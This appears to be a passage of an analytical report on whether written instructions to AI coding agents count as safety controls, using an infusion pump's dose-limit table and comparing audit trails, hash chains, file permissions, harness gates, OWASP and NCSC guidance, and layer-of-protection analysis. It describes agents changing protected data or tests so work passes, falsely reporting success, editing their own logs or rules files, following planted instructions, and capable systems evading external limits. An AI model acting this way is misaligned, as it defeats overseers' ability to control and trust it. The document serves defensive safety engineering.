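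The first instruction fails the independence requirement even if the agent follows it perfectly, because every entry still comes from the agent and an investigator has nothing to compare it with. A test showing that the agent logged all 10,000 edits would be good evidence of its reliability, but it would not make the log independent. The measured-reliability view cannot help here because the rule concerns the source of the record, not its error rate.

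To meet the requirement, a program that the agent does not control has to write the entries. For example, a logging service running under a separate account could receive every attempted edit and record the agent's account, the file, the old and new values, and the time from its own clock before letting the edit go ahead. The service also has to catch edits that the agent makes by running a script, which a log covering only the agent's usual editing tool would miss.

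The second instruction leaves the agent able to edit the log, and the draft Annex 11 requires that this be impossible. The manufacturer could meet the requirement by, for example, keeping the log under an account that the agent cannot use and allowing only new entries.

| Requirement | "Log every change" | "Never edit the log" | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11: the trail records actions independently | Fails, because the agent writes the entries | Does not address this | A separate service writes each entry |
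| Part 11: changes do not obscure earlier information | Fails if the agent leaves out the old value | Does not ensure it, because overwriting is possible | The service stores the old value with every change |
| Annex 11 (2011): a system-generated trail, subject to risk assessment | Fails where the assessment calls for a trail | No explicit clause on editing the trail | An automatic log, with regular review |
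| Draft Annex 11: no user can edit the trail | Does not address this | Fails, because editing is possible | A locked log, and no administrator rights for the agent |
| SEC 17a-4: write-once storage, or a trail that allows re-creation | Fails, because entries may be missing | Fails as a substitute for either option | Write-once storage, or a complete history of old versions |

The agent can supply the reason for an edit, which the logging service cannot determine itself. The service can record that the 10 became a 12 and refuse an edit that comes without a reason, as envisaged in the draft Annex 11. An instruction can improve the reasons the agent gives, but the service can't verify that they are true. The draft makes checking the reason a key part of the review, and assigns the review to someone not directly involved in the work.

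### Preventing a change and revealing one

A locked log prevents changes. A manufacturer can also arrange a log so that changes remain possible but leave evidence. One common method is a *hash chain*. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, and any change to the data almost certainly changes that value. In a chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and from the hash before it. Ng and colleagues write this as

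h*ᵢ* = H(e*ᵢ*, h*ᵢ*₋₁)

where e*ᵢ* is the *i*-th entry, h*ᵢ* is its hash and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, but a toy function is enough to show the mechanism. Multiply the new dose limit by 7, add 3 times the previous hash, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

The log has three entries: a pharmacist sets the limit for drug A to 10, the agent changes it to 12, and a pharmacist sets the limit for drug B to 5. Someone then alters the second entry to read 10, so the limit for drug A appears never to have changed.

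| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Recalculated after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drug A set to 10 | 7 × 10 + 3 × 0 = 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2. Drug A changed to 12 | 7 × 12 + 3 × 70 = 294 | 92 | 78 |
| 3. Drug B set to 5 | 7 × 5 + 3 × 92 = 311 | 8 | 67 |

A checking program recalculates the second hash from the altered entry and gets 78, but the log contains 92. If the forger replaces the 92 with 78, the third hash should then be 67, but the log still contains 8. The forger therefore has to replace every later hash as well.

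Recomputing the hashes takes a moment for three entries, and a computer would not need much longer for three million. Once the forger has written 78 and 67 into the log, the chain is consistent again. The alteration can be detected only if someone has kept a copy of the original final hash, 8, where the forger cannot reach it. For electronic records that people sign on paper, the draft Annex 11 similarly suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page, so that any later change to the record invalidates the signature. The pump's pharmacists could do the same by signing a page that shows the log's final hash.

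The toy function would also miss a forgery that changed the 12 to 113, because the hash would still be 92. With a function like SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute. Ng and colleagues claim only that a chain makes forgery as hard as forging the verifier, since an agent that can edit the program that checks the log does not need to edit the log itself.

If the agent made a change that nobody logged, the hash chain has no entry for it and still looks valid. The chain can show that the second entry is false, but not that it used to read 12. A hash chain alone would therefore not satisfy the SEC's audit-trail alternative, which requires enough information to re-create the original. The firm would also need to keep a copy of the old version.

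Detecting a change prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The draft Annex 11 calls for a review of the trail before a manufacturer releases a batch of medicine, unless the manufacturer can justify the risk of finding a change later. A pump manufacturer could do the same before each software release and catch the 12 before it reached a hospital. This would not work for a model that adjusts the infusion rate directly, because the trail, though accurate, would show the excessive rate only after the patient had received it.

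### Hard and soft evidence

An agent usually finishes a task with a message about what it has done, such as "I corrected the test and did not change the dose-limit table". Ng and colleagues call this *soft evidence*, because anyone who relies on it has to trust content that the model generated. *Hard evidence* can be checked without trusting the model. They define it as evidence that a deterministic program can accept or reject, given the recorded event, the property in question and some outside reference data, but without access to the agent's internal state.

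The release check against the pharmacists' signed copy provides hard evidence that the table has not changed. A program can compare the hashes of the two tables, and the result does not depend on the agent's message.

One log can contain both hard and soft evidence. If a separate service records that the agent changed a value at 14:05, the entry is hard evidence of the edit. The agent's reason for the edit, stored in the same entry, is soft evidence. A hash chain proves that nobody has altered the reason since it was recorded, but not that the reason was true.

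Hard evidence can also support the wrong conclusion. If the agent changed the 10 to 12, rerunning the pump's failing test would give hard evidence only that the software passes a mistaken test. Ng and colleagues similarly concede that unreliable tests still produce wrong decisions. Someone has to choose the right property to check, which for the pump is agreement with the signed table.

Many agent products already record the evidence an auditor would need but do not require it before accepting a submission. Ng and colleagues audited the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 9 capture file changes and 11 capture tool output. Only two document a check that blocks a submission until the evidence is present, and one of those is a benchmark, not a product. The same paper examines 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model wrongly reported success. The minimum evidence that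 would have exposed the false report was a captured log in 8 cases and a test run in 7. The researchers made these judgements themselves, with hindsight and in support of a position, so the numbers are better treated as illustrations than as estimates of how often such checks would work.

### What a rules file can document

Section 11.10(k)(2) of Part 11 requires revision and change control for system documentation, with an audit trail of how that documentation developed over time. The text of an instruction, such as a rules file that tells an agent how to maintain pump software, can reasonably count as system documentation. The manufacturer would keep the file under version control, so that each version has an author, a date and an approval.

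The file then shows what the manufacturer asked of the agent on a given day, but not what the agent did. A rule can be in the file and still be missing from the model's input. If the logging service also records the input the model received in each session, investigators can distinguish an agent that received a rule and broke it from one that never received it. They would correct the first problem by changing the model or restricting its access, and the second by changing how the rules load.

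The agent should not be able to edit the rules file without approval either. Otherwise it could delete "never edit the log" and then edit the log without breaking any current rule.

Paragraph (j) of the same section does treat written rules as a control. To deter falsification, companies must have and follow written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions under their electronic signatures. These policies work because a person who falsifies a record can be punished. A model faces no such punishment, although those who would give instructions limited credit as controls reply that people vary too, and that companies manage them by procedure. For the pump, the engineer who approves the agent's work would naturally be the one to sign, and the policy gives that engineer a reason to check the work.

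### Language models in medicines manufacturing

European regulators have also drafted rules on whether language models may do this work. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, published for consultation with the revised Annex 11, covers only AI models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff should always be responsible for ensuring that the model's output is suitable.

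An audit trail protects data integrity, so a language model told to keep the only record of changes in a medicines factory would probably fall under the draft exclusion. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of tokens might produce identical outputs, but the exclusion would still apply because the draft explicitly names language models.

The exclusion may not last, because responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing such models, according to *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA organised a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts followed by a closed session for the drafting group. EMA asked how far guardrails can reliably prevent or contain fabricated data, and what evidence would justify relying on them, such as validation data, stress tests and failure analyses. It also asked how guardrails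 can stay effective when the model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

It is unclear from EMA's questions whether a system prompt counts as a guardrail. If it does, a manufacturer would need evidence of its effect. EMA also asked whether Annex 22 needs its own provisions against tampering or whether Annex 11 already covers this, so the two drafts may still change together.

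For now, the exclusion is a proposal and not a binding rule. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a compliance guide the consultancy updated on 19 October, still treats the July 2025 text as a consultation draft. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that the ban may not survive but that this does not matter, because other parts of the draft would remain difficult for language models to meet. One of these is proof that test data are independent of training data, which a manufacturer can't easily give when it does not know what the model was trained on.

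On 2 April 2026, the US FDA issued a warning letter to a small Michigan drug manufacturer that had relied on AI output without reviewing it (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. FDA treated the failure to review these documents as a violation of the rule that makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving them. Inspectors also found that the company had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing its drugs. According to the letter, the owner replied that the AI agent "never told you it was required".

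The owner had treated the agent's silence as evidence that nothing was missing, which is the weakest kind of soft evidence. An instruction to "comply with all FDA requirements" would not have changed the company's duty. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for this work. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise advises companies that they remain fully responsible for what their AI tools produce.

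The case does not test AI use in isolation, because FDA also cited insects and filth in the factory and a lack of microbiological testing, and the company had already stopped production. The letter still shows that FDA applied an existing rule about human review and did not need a new one for AI.

### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It would matter for the later version of the pump, in which a model adjusts the infusion rate. It is less likely to cover the coding agent, which is a development tool and not part of the device.

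The duty does not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, it is 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A high-risk system on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though separate arrangements cover systems that public authorities use.

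Article 12 logs are meant to help identify situations in which the AI system may present a risk. If the pump's model writes the log on instruction, the instruction to log each rate could drop out of the model's input along with the instruction to respect the dose limits, and the log would then have a gap at the moment of the overdose. A manufacturer might still argue that the log is automatic because the model is part of the AI system. This argument is harder to dismiss under Article 12 than under Part 11, because Article 12 does not contain the word "independently".

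## The case for giving instructions no credit

In a safety argument, a protective measure gets credit for what it does after something else has gone wrong. The pump's dose check gets credit because it blocks a dangerous rate after a nurse has typed it. On the no-credit view, any measure meant to constrain a model must likewise hold when the model misbehaves. The rule "never change the approved dose-limit table" cannot meet this standard because it works only by influencing the model's choice of output, so it has already failed whenever the model chooses the forbidden edit.

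A defender of the rule can reply that it makes such edits rarer. Supporters of the no-credit view can accept this and still refuse credit. If the manufacturer fits better bearings, the pump's motor fails less often, and the safety argument includes a lower failure rate for the motor but does not list the bearings as a protective device next to the dose check. Similarly, any improvement from a rule in the prompt belongs in the failure rate the manufacturer claims for the agent as a whole. The strictest supporters would reject that rate too, since it comes from past tasks and the next task will be different.

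### The reference monitor

This argument comes from computer security. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel of specialists to plan the necessary research. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the designers of commercial systems had assumed any violation would be an accident. Their controls could limit the effects of accidental errors, but could not stop a user who deliberately tried to take over the operating system.

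The report's solution was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file or other resource against a policy on who may do what. Every access must go through the monitor, those it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. The operating system's check on the pump's table is a modern version of this idea.

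An instruction fails the first condition even when it is in the model's input. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to raise a test rate from 10 to 12 throughout the project, and the agent runs one find-and-replace command over 200 files, including the dose-limit table. The operating system checks each write separately and blocks the write to the table. An instruction not to edit the table provides no such check, because the model outputs the command once and computes nothing while it runs.

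The second condition applies to both the wording of the rule and its effect. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from an open-source security community, warns that an outside contributor or the agent itself can modify a rules file and so steer every later session. The manufacturer can prevent this by locking the file, but that protects only the wording, because everything else the agent reads enters the same input and can push the model's output away from the rule. By contrast, text in a supplier's data sheet cannot change what the operating system allows an account to do.

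As for the third condition, the rule is short, but the model that applies it has billions of weights, and the manufacturer can test the model but cannot analyse it completely. Anderson put little trust in tests as proof of security. The Air Force's evidence included attempts by "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into systems, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson argued that even if a team failed, the system's security would be unknown. By the same reasoning, 1,000 sessions in which the agent left the table alone would not rule out an input that could make it edit the table.

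File permissions also have trouble meeting the third condition. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has analysed all of them. Supporters of the no-credit view therefore have to limit the credit they give an ordinary operating system, and give more to something simpler, such as the memory-protection hardware in a small processor. This weakens the contrast between file permissions and instructions, but the operating system still meets the first two conditions much better than an instruction does.

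Another fair objection is that Anderson was worried about malicious users, while the pump's agent is only trying to make a test pass. A weaker control might be enough against honest mistakes. But even the 1972 controls against accidents were outside the program that made the mistake. An agent that tries one method after another to pass a test may also find a workaround that a careless person would never look for.

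### Five ways to make the dose-limit table immutable

The manufacturer can protect the table in several ways, and each has its own off switch.

| Method | What enforces it | Who can switch it off | What to verify before crediting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions, with the table under a separate account | The operating system | The file's owner or an administrator | The agent's account owns neither the table nor its folder and cannot gain administrator rights |
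| Read-only mount, which attaches a folder to the agent's system for reading only | The operating system of the host machine | An administrator of the host | The agent cannot change the mount, and no writable path leads to the same files |
| Write-once storage | The storage device or service | Nobody, or a privileged administrator, depending on the product and mode | The mode and retention period are right, and the build fetches the approved version |
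| Protected branch with required review | The service that hosts the code | Repository administrators and anyone with bypass rights | The agent cannot approve, bypass or administer, and releases come only from this branch |
| Memory protection or write-protected flash in the pump | The processor or the memory chip | Privileged software, or a person with a service tool | The model's program has no such privileges, and the dose check reads the protected copy |

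On Linux, the right to delete or rename a file depends on the folder's permissions, not the file's. If the table is read-only but its folder is writable, the agent cannot change the 10 to a 12, but it can rename the table and save a new one under the old name. An engineer should try deleting and renaming the table as well as writing to it, both from the agent's account and through every script the agent can start.

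A read-only mount suits an agent that needs broad rights, for example to install packages. Developers often run such an agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. Even if the agent is an administrator inside the container, it cannot write to the table as long as the container lacks the privilege to change its mounts.

Write-once storage suits approved versions of the table and the record of changes better than it suits a working file. When the pharmacists revise a limit, they store a new version and the old one stays. Some cloud services let other users store a newer version under the same name. A build script that fetches the latest table might then get one the agent wrote. To prevent this, the script should request a specific version or compare the table's hash with the hash the pharmacists signed.

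With a protected branch, the agent can still edit its own copy of the table. It changes the 10 to a 12 on its own branch, a separate line of development in the version-control system, and the faulty test passes there. The agent then proposes to merge the result into the protected main branch, but the hosting service refuses the merge until a designated reviewer approves it. OWASP recommends requiring specific reviewers for sensitive files, but it also warns that reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for and miss edits elsewhere, which it calls the most common review failure with coding agents.

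The service can guarantee that a pharmacist approved the merge, but not that the pharmacist noticed the 12. The branch therefore deserves only as much credit as the pharmacist's reliability at spotting a changed limit justifies, unless an automatic check also blocks the merge when the limit differs from the signed table. The file that assigns the reviewers needs the same protection as the table, because otherwise the agent could propose a new reviewer.

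The last method applies to the model inside the running pump. Memory-protection hardware stops an unprivileged program from writing to certain addresses, and some flash chips can lock a region until the next restart. Engineers have to check for components that bypass the protection, such as a controller that moves data to and from memory without involving the processor. They also have to find out which copy of the table the dose check uses, because many devices copy data from flash into working memory at start-up, and locking the flash does not protect that copy. The pump also needs a way to receive new limits, so the safety argument has to cover the program that installs updates and its check that each update is genuine.

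### Agent safety as a runtime contract

Ng and colleagues extend the argument from files to everything an agent does. They mainly dispute the idea that developers can make agents safe through training, but their argument also applies to instructions, since a model follows an instruction only because training has made it likely to. They propose a "runtime contract" enforced by the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the outside world. One part blocks dangerous actions in advance, and the other requires hard evidence before a task counts as finished.

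One reason Ng and colleagues give is that training optimises a statistical estimate of what people want, and a model under enough optimisation pressure starts to exploit the difference between the estimate and the real preference. A requirement for human approval before a command runs is a formal rule rather than an estimate. People and agents can get around formal rules too, but Ng and colleagues argue that such violations are visible and engineers can fix them within hours, while a model that exploits its reward may do so silently. They also argue that training covers a limited set of situations, whereas a list of permitted tools works the same way in situations nobody foresaw.

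Their third reason, the most relevant to instructions, is that a model's training is a single layer of defence with no backup. Adding more instructions does not add layers, since they all depend on the same training. If a long session or a misleading document makes the model disregard "never change the table", it may well disregard "check with a pharmacist first" too.

Ng and colleagues describe a layered harness for a coding agent that fixes bugs. The agent works in a sandbox without network access. It may read, write, search and run tests freely, but it needs human approval to delete files or push code to a shared repository. Another layer limits writes to particular source and test folders, which for the pump would exclude the folder with the dose-limit table. Further layers monitor for suspicious sequences of actions and undo changes after an alert.

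For a model that acts inside a product, the harness needs a gate. An O'Reilly article describes a purchasing agent that tries to approve a $1,200,000 invoice when its limit is $50,000. A short program compares the two numbers, discards the action and notifies a person. The check works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, but it requires the action to arrive in a structured form, such as a named command with an amount. The pump suits this kind of check because its motor has to receive the rate as a number anyway.

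Ng and colleagues support their position with a survey of 52 public incidents involving agents and language models, from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed only one incident mainly to the model's own goals, and it involved CICERO, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

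These numbers support the no-credit view less strongly than they appear to. As with the false success reports, the researchers made these judgements themselves, in support of their own position. They assumed a harness that worked, so the count leaves out badly configured ones. They also counted input and output filters, some of which are themselves trained models. According to the O'Reilly article, a gate must be ordinary deterministic code, because a second model brings back the weakness of the first. The count of 40 incidents therefore cannot be read as the number a reference monitor would have stopped. A collection of failures also cannot show how often an instruction worked. Ng and colleagues describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident.

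Their audit of public documentation for 12 agent systems is easier to check. Two of the systems have an evidence gate, four have a partial one and six have none. The two are OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose gate largely depends on the automated tests that each customer has set up.

This part of the audit covers only whether a system requires evidence before it accepts finished work. A product can score "no" and still enforce other restrictions, as Claude Code does by letting users block actions with hooks. Given these results, the pump manufacturer should not expect a purchased agent to reject an unsupported claim that the table is unchanged, and will probably have to build that check into its own release process.

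Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, tested a harness of this kind on an agent that responds to cyberattacks. The agent can disconnect machines from a network, so a mistake could cut off a server the whole company needs. A program called Agent-Lock treats the agent as untrusted and checks each action it proposes against a policy. Addington ran 50 synthetic cases five times each. In 15 of them, the logs contained planted instructions or falsely implicated the company's own machines. On those 15, a GPT-4 agent without guardrails carried out a destructive or incorrect action 22% of the time. Requiring the agent to propose actions in a fixed format reduced this only to 18%, while Agent-Lock reduced it to zero.

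Agent-Lock interfered little with the agent's work. The agent still resolved 94% of the genuine threats, compared with 98% without Agent-Lock, and the checks took an average of 54 milliseconds. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes without Agent-Lock. Zero violations in 75 runs is also only modest evidence on its own. But the policy blocks any disruptive action against the most critical machines, whichever model proposes it, so that part of the result should hold for other models.

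A more serious objection is that a very capable system might get around external limits. Ng and colleagues reply that the same capability would let it deceive the people who evaluate it, so relying on the model alone would be no safer. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not settle how much credit the limits deserve. If an agent can find and exploit a flaw in an operating system, the limits get weaker as the agent improves. A manufacturer that claims credit for a file permission should therefore test it with an agent at least as capable as the one it uses, and test it again after an upgrade.

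### Guidance from OWASP, the NCSC and vendors

OWASP takes a similar position in its security guidance. According to *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a system prompt should not be treated as a secret, "nor should it be used as a security control". Developers must not delegate critical controls, such as checks on what a user may do, to the model "either through the system prompt or otherwise". These controls must be deterministic and auditable, and OWASP considers language models currently unsuited to that.

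One of OWASP's examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt includes a $5,000 daily transaction limit. By OWASP's reasoning, the main problem is that the bank relies on the model to apply the limit, rather than that a customer might discover it. The pump manufacturer would make the same mistake if it put the dose limits into the running model's prompt and left out the dose check.

OWASP (2026) replaced that edition on 3 August 2026 with wording that seems softer. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* summarises the new advice as being that "hidden context", which includes system prompts, should not be the *sole* security control for authorisation or policy enforcement. A manufacturer could follow this advice by combining an instruction with a file permission. The new wording allows the instruction as an extra measure but does not specify how much protection it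 provides.

Other changes in 2026 favour enforcement. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third on its list. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend its guidance towards practical enforcement while an agent runs. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the announcement that security has to assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around it.

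The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published similar advice in David C's article on prompt injection. The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them, because the model has no security boundary between instructions and data. David C advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C cautions, it may not be a good use for a language model.

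David C also passes on the design rule that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose information it is processing. Under this rule, an agent that reads a supplier's data sheet would have no more power over the dose-limit table than the supplier, who presumably has none.

Anthropic's advice to block actions with hooks rather than rules files follows the same reasoning, but enforced settings are only useful while they are on. OWASP's coding guide warns that many developers run agents in modes that skip the confirmation prompts and accept every action automatically. A manufacturer that wants credit for those prompts would have to prevent its engineers from turning them off.

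Most of this guidance is about attackers, who can keep rewording an input until the model complies. The pump's faulty test does not adapt like that, so the guidance doesn't prove that an instruction would be equally unreliable against it. However, the recommended safeguards would stop the forbidden edit in either case, so the manufacturer does not have to work out which threat is more likely.

### Enforcement also depends on fallible people

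A critic could argue that enforced restrictions, like instructions, depend on people writing them correctly, and people make mistakes in file permissions and gate policies. In 2025 researchers extracted customer data through Salesforce's agent platform by sending it to a domain on the company's list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had expired, and according to the O'Reilly article, the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Ng and colleagues cite a case in which press reports linked a 13-hour disruption at Amazon to a coding agent, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

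Engineers can inspect and test a configuration in a way they cannot inspect and test a model's response to an instruction. Someone could have checked who owned each domain on the trusted list. After the correction, the mistake would not have come back unless the list or a registration changed.

For the pump's table, the operating system's decision depends on the account, the file and the operation requested. With three accounts, two files and four operations (writing, deleting, renaming and changing permissions), an engineer has 24 combinations to test, and a script can repeat the tests before every release. The same 24 tests would reveal much less about an instruction, because its effect also depends on everything else in the model's input.

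Addington describes how a team can manage a policy over time. Engineers propose each change, colleagues review it, and the team replays recorded cases against the new version before using it. The log of every decision includes the policy version in force. If a gate allows a harmful action, investigators can find the rule responsible and see who approved it.

Addington also proves that Agent-Lock will not disrupt the most critical machines. The proof assumes that the labels marking those machines are correct, that the tools do only what their specifications describe, and that an attacker can manipulate at most one log entry per decision and cannot alter the labels or the enforcement code. Any of these assumptions could be false in practice, but each is specific enough to check, and Agent-Lock depends less on correct labels because it treats any unknown machine as critical. For an instruction,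 the main assumption would be that the model follows it, which is what the manufacturer needs to prove.

The answer works only if someone carries out the checks, and nobody checked the chlorine site's shutoff valves. On the no-credit view, an untested file permission deserves no more credit than the sentence in the rules file.

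## The case for limited credit as a procedure

Factories and hospitals control many dangers with written procedures and people trained to follow them. People sometimes skip or misread steps, but safety practice still gives some procedures a little credit for reducing risk. The pump manufacturer's rule, "never change the approved dose-limit table", works much like a procedure because it is written in ordinary language, the model usually follows it, and nothing physical prevents a breach. On the limited-credit view, the manufacturer could therefore claim a modest risk reduction for the rule, up to a fixed limit that good test results would not raise.

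No standards body or well-known researcher appears to hold exactly this position, but parts of it have support. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST count organisational policies and procedures as controls. Some writers on drug manufacturing also argue that the industry already has ways to manage variability in people and can manage variability in models similarly. The rest of the view, including any numerical credit for an instruction, is reconstructed from how chemical plants credit human operators.

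People who build agents tend to be more cautious. *AI-GRACE* recommends that, where feasible, consequential prohibitions be enforced in a way that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets them. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes an agent system, calls constraints in the system prompt "advisory" and adds a firewall that intercepts tool calls.

### How drug manufacturers manage variable people

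Drapeau, who advises drug manufacturers on AI, observes that people give different answers to the same question on different days, yet nobody demands that they be deterministic. Companies instead write procedures, qualify people for particular tasks, monitor their work and reassess them when conditions change. The consultant Ulrich Köllisch makes a similar point in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* about visual inspection, a variable process that companies already validate with statistics.

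Drapeau models the qualification of AI on a test that manufacturers of sterile drugs run on their filling lines. Operators fill containers with a growth medium instead of the drug and carry out every intervention the real process requires. The room, the process and the people pass or fail together. Drapeau would likewise qualify a specific person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and would reassess the combination if any part changed. For the pump, that would mean testing the engineer, the agent, the model version and the rules file together on realistic maintenance work.

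Drapeau places the final control with a qualified person and does not propose credit for an instruction to a model. The draft Annex 22, which is not yet in force and excludes language models from critical uses, similarly relies more on human review when a company has tested its model less. If such a model informs a human decision, PIC/S wants the company to monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

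The draft accepts written rules as controls on people. Companies may use procedures, technical barriers or both to keep staff who have seen a model's test data from helping to train that model. If a company is too small to separate these staff from the training team, someone who has seen the data may work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

PIC/S also wants a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau doubts that most companies have ever measured the error rate of their human processes, so the reliability of a person following a procedure is often unknown. Chemical companies have tried harder than most to measure it.

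### Layer-of-protection analysis

Their usual method is *layer-of-protection analysis*, or LOPA. According to CEP's *LOPA*, an introduction in a chemical engineering magazine, analysts consider one cause and one consequence at a time. They estimate how often the cause occurs, multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails, and compare the result with the risk the company will tolerate.

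Suppose a pressure sensor fails once in 10 years and lets the pressure in a vessel rise. An operator who hears a separate alarm fails to respond correctly one time in 10, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The vessel then bursts about once in 10,000 years. If the alarm used the same faulty sensor, it would stay silent, and the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years.

The multiplication works only for an *independent protection layer*. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* says such a layer must be specific, meaning designed to prevent the consequence in question; independent of the cause and of the other layers; dependable enough to justify the claimed probability; and auditable, so that someone can check that it still works. A procedure can qualify. IEC (2003) gives an emergency plan as an example of a protection layer, but defines every protection layer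 as an independent mechanism.

The usual credit for an operator's response to an alarm is a probability of failure of 0.1, or a risk reduction factor of 10. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say that a procedure and a training programme are not enough to earn this credit. They prefer drills, in which a supervisor hands a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and times the response. Three companies ran 98 such drills on 12 kinds of alarm, and the operators responded correctly and in time every time. The drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm. Bridges and colleagues also suggest doubling any observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event.

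Not everyone accepts the figure. Logerot's *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* reports that some companies give human responses no credit, partly because human error is hard to measure.

The credit for a plant's ordinary control system has almost the same limit. The first edition of IEC 61511 kept it below 10, and the second allows 10 or less, according to a podcast by Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy. The plant still has to document and test the function to claim even that much.

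The table compares these credits with some for physical devices. The relief valve's value comes from AIChE's *Examples of Active IPLs*, a handbook table for rough screening, and the last two values come from Bridges and colleagues.

| Measure | Probability of failure | Risk reduction factor | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 | 10 | Drills or other validation, and an operator whose error did not start the event |
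| Ordinary control system | 0.1 at best | 10 at most | Sufficient independence from the cause |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 100 | A service that does not impair the valve |
| Captive key, which a worker can remove only after setting the first valve correctly | 0.01 | 100 | Strict control over copies of the key |
| Swing elbow, a pipe section that connects to only one line at a time | 0.001 | 1,000 | Piping that cannot connect both lines at once |

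The last two devices physically prevent a worker's mistake, much as a file permission prevents an agent's. They receive ten to a hundred times as much credit as the operator's response.

### The pump rule and the first three tests

The rule does fairly well on specificity because it names the table and forbids changing it, whereas "Be careful with safety data" would be too vague. However, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the Buncefield depot explosion, also requires a layer to be complete, meaning that it can detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. The rule supplies only part of the decision. The model still has to detect that an edit will affect the table, which is easy when the edit names the file and harder when a script rewrites 200 files.

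On dependability, a factor of 10 would mean that the rule prevents at least nine in ten of the forbidden edits the agent would otherwise have made. Bridges and colleagues let experts accept a failure probability of 0.1 for a human response without further calculation if four statements are all false. One is that the action gives no feedback that it has worked. That would be true of the agent, because nothing happens when it leaves a file alone. The manufacturer would therefore have to test the rule.

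Testing an agent is much easier than testing an operator. The manufacturer can run the faulty test hundreds of times overnight, with and without the rule, and count the edits. One failure in ten is a modest target, and a good model may well meet it on this task. But the rule is easier to follow in a short test session than during a long day's work with conflicting requests, so the manufacturer should either test long sessions too or mark the result down, as Bridges and colleagues do for stress.

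The rule can also pass the audit test. Under the fuel-storage guidance, companies should ask how a layer's performance could degrade, what checks would reveal this and how often to make them. The rule's performance could degrade if the supplier replaced the model or a colleague added a conflicting rule. To check for this, the manufacturer can record the model version and the full input for each session, and repeat the drills after every change. A plant cannot record everything an operator saw and thought before responding to an alarm, so in this respect the agent is easier to audit than a person.

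### When the model is both cause and protection

The rule has a serious problem with independence. Suppose the faulty test contains the comment "approved rate for this drug: 12", and the agent takes this to mean that pharmacists have raised the limit and the table is out of date. This misreading both gives the agent a reason to change the 10 to a 12 and disables the rule, because the agent no longer regards the old table as the approved one.

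If the agent misreads a test in this way in one task out of 100, an analyst who credited the rule with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 would expect a forbidden edit in one task out of 1,000. But if the misreading always causes the agent to break the rule, the true rate is still one in 100.

Under the LOPA criteria that Bridges and colleagues describe, an operator whose error started an event likewise cannot count as the layer that stops it. Whatever caused the error, such as fatigue, distraction or a faulty instruction, may still be present when the operator has to act again. In the agent's case, the misleading comment is still in the model's input when the model determines whether the rule applies.

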